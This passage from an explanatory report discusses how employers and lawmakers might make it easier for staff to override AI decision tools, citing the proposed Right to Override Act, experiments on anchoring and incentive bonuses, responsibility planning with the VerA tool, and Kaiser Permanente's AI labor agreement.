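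The federal *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) goes further. The bill, which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would protect health professionals who override AI. The reprisals it would forbid include bad performance reviews, which most staff are more likely to face than dismissal. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would also require training, set up committees that include non-managers, and restrict the sharing of override data that identifies individual clinicians. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026.

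The restriction on data addresses a real fear, since staff in Allegheny County became cautious when they learned that analysts were counting their overrides. But it could also block useful feedback. A clinician who makes poor overrides needs to hear about them, and somebody has to know who she is to tell her. A hospital could send the results to her and to a colleague who helps her learn from them, and keep them out of her appraisal.

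Without waiting for a law, an employer could promise in writing to judge an override by what the employee knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. Staff would need to know about the promise. Melissa Beebe, for example, feared a punishment that UC Davis says it doesn't normally impose. Supervisors would also need to know about it, because the managers in Kremer's experiment penalised even successful overrides.

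### Changing the routine

Most measures to make overriding easier have never been properly tested in a workplace. The table lists the main ones and the best evidence for each.

| Measure | What it changes for staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort to accept and to reject | Overriding no longer means extra work | Proposed |
| Auditing acceptances as well as overrides | Following the system no longer avoids questions | Proposed; related laboratory studies give mixed results |
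| Recording one's own judgement first | Staff form a view before they see the output | Experiments, one of them with practising professionals |
| Protecting good-faith overrides | A failed override costs less | Proposed |
| Paying for independent judgement | Checking is worth the effort | One online experiment |
| Answering feedback | Staff learn whether an objection was right | Proposed; interviews describe what happens without it |
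| Naming a person responsible for each system | Staff know who can fix a fault | Proposed |
| Involving staff in selection | Staff can object before the employer has committed itself | In use in workplaces, with no measured effect on overrides |

The simplest way to make a right to override usable is to make overriding the system take the same effort as accepting its output. Unlike the Home Office with its immigration tool, an employer could ask for a reason in both cases or in neither. If staff accept 184 scores in a month and must spend a minute explaining each, the explanations take about three hours. Staff may also stop thinking about what they write. It might be better to ask for a short reason in a random tenth of all cases, chosen before anyone knows whether the employee will agree with the system.

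A random audit of acceptances could work on a similar scale. If a caseworker accepts 20 scores in a month and each file has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, there is an 88% chance that the auditor will read at least one. She can expect to be asked about her acceptances nearly every month, though the auditor reads only two of them on average.

The evidence is better for asking people to record their own judgement first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who first wrote down a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including requiring them to decide on their own first. People followed bad advice less often than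 when they only received explanations with the AI's answer, but they most disliked the designs that worked best.

People apparently become more attached to their own view when they give an answer before seeing the tool's. This helps if the tool is poor or the employee has information the tool lacks, but does harm if the tool is more accurate than the employee. An agency should therefore know how accurate both are before it requires staff to answer first, which few agencies do.

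The rule would also produce a useful record. Suppose staff initially disagree with 40 of 200 high scores but override only 16. The agency would then know that they gave way in the other 24 cases, which it could not tell from the 8% override rate alone. It would still have to ask staff in confidence whether the score had persuaded them.

A caseworker who records that a child is in danger before seeing the tool's score, and then accepts a low score, has created evidence against herself. If she expects a lawyer to read her first answer, she may keep it vague. The same record could help her if she does override the score, since mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly when she had read the scan before looking at the AI's result.

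### Paying people to think for themselves

People can have a reason to follow a system they could improve on even if nobody is watching them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why with a simple model. Let *q* be the chance that the system is right, *h* the chance that the person would be right if she worked out the answer herself, *c* the effort this takes, and *S* how much better off she is for being right than for being wrong. She follows the system whenever

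*q* ≥ *h* − *c* / *S*.

If *S* is 2 and *c* is 0.2, she will follow a system that is right 70% of the time unless she is more than 80% likely to be right herself. At 78% she would do better than the system, but not by enough to justify the effort. She is reasoning correctly and may know exactly how good the system is, so neither better training nor a clearer explanation of the output would change her decision.

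Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. If *c* is the effort this takes and *h* is the person's chance of being right, a bonus of *c* / *h* removes the distortion because, on average, it exactly offsets the effort. In this example, someone with an 80% chance of being right would need a bonus of 0.25.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 Americans recruited online. Each participant had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and saw the AI's answer and confidence for each one. Participants could accept the answer with one click or solve the image themselves. A third of them earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Another third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence more if they had solved the image themselves. The rest earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence more if they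 had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

| | Ordinary pay | Same bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images classified in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. When the bonus was available on every image, however, many chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer anyway. Some of them must have agreed with it, but others said they did it for the money. Both groups with bonuses also relied less on the AI where it was better than people.

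The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the fall in reliance. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement was one percentage point, or 0.09 of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary statistical test would not come close to detecting a difference that small. Their test gave some participants more weight than others and seems to have counted those weights as extra people. The targeted bonus had its largest effect, about 7 points, on images where people tended to do better than the AI. The theory predicts a gain there, but this result has the same statistical problem.

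The people with the targeted bonus were also slower. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 under ordinary pay. An agency with a queue of referrals might reasonably prefer the ordinary scheme.

Holstein and colleagues recognise that it would be hard to pay such bonuses to a caseworker. She has a fixed salary, and her agency may not learn for years, if ever, whether she was right. They think medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation are more promising, because employers there already log individual decisions and often find out the results. In the formula, the distortion also shrinks if checking takes less effort, so other employers could allow more time for each case or put the relevant records on the same screen as the score. Unlike bonuses, these changes would not let staff earn extra pay by pretending to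 check.

### Someone who can fix the fault

Adensamer and colleagues argue that an employer should hold staff responsible only for what they can control: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." If an agency requires a caseworker to use a score but gives her no way to examine or correct it, they think she can't be accountable for the discrimination it causes. This is a claim about what is fair, and a court or an inquiry might still blame her.

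They describe a "responsibility vacuum" that can arise when an organisation introduces a system. Managers choose it, a vendor builds it, a technical team installs it, somebody else looks after the data, and staff make the decisions. Each of them can believe that a particular fault is someone else's responsibility. Wells and Park's fictional nurse, who spent a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling software, faced this problem.

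Their remedy is a planning exercise, with a free online tool called VerA that they developed with the Vienna Chamber of Labour. The employer lists everyone involved with the system, then enters who has each task, who must deal with each kind of failure, who has the power to stop the system or correct its data, and how these people can complain to one another. The tool flags any task assigned to nobody and anyone responsible for something they have no power to change. It also warns if the people who evaluate the system have other duties towards it, since they may not want to find fault with their own work.

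In Allegheny County, call screeners corrected mistaken scores one at a time for more than two years before the county fixed the database fault that caused them. If each correction had gone to a named person whose job was to look for patterns, that person might have noticed that families with long records kept appearing to have none. That person would also have needed the authority to get the database repaired, and staff would have needed a reason to keep reporting corrections. Screeners and supervisors in the county said they usually got no response to their comments on the tool, and some stopped sending any.

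A useful reply would tell the caseworker whether she was right and what had changed because of her message. If she was wrong, it would explain why, so that she wouldn't repeat the mistake. The reply also affects whether an objection is worth the trouble, since a report that leads to a repair helps every family with the same problem, while an override helps only one.

None of this has been tested in a trial. Adensamer and colleagues planned to test their guidelines and VerA in case studies, but because of the pandemic they consulted experts and representatives of workers and industry instead. A tool like this can show that nobody has been named for a job, but the employer can then name somebody who has no time to do it.

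### Giving staff a say in the choice

Most of these measures help staff disagree with a system that someone else has already chosen, but some American health systems now involve workers earlier. In 2025 Kaiser Permanente signed an agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* calls it the first comprehensive agreement in which a major US health employer gives staff a say at every stage of decisions about AI, from identifying a problem to designing the tool and training people to use it. A small senior group sets the overall strategy, and thousands of frontline teams suggest problems that AI might solve. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at the hospital chain HCA and at Mayo Clinic also help shape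 AI investments and tool design.

This goes well beyond the EU's AI Act, which requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system but not to take their advice. It also lets staff object to what a system predicts, or to how much time they will have to check it, which a right to override cannot do.

Even so, involving staff might lead to fewer overrides. Researchers studying the Kaiser negotiations found that frontline workers were more open to AI when reassurance came from union representatives they knew personally. That openness is good if the representatives examined the tool carefully, but otherwise their colleagues may accept its output too readily because people they trust have vouched for it, as Tapestry's allocators may have done.

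The agreement has not settled every dispute at Kaiser. In July 2026, call centre nurses there said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). Their complaint is partly about monitoring, and the agreement may not cover all of these nurses. Still, a nurse whose employer times her calls may find it hard to stop and question a recommendation, even if a colleague helped choose the software.

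It is too early to say whether Kaiser's staff will be more willing to override the tools they helped choose. The agreement will be easier to judge once a frontline team has opposed a tool that senior managers wanted to buy.
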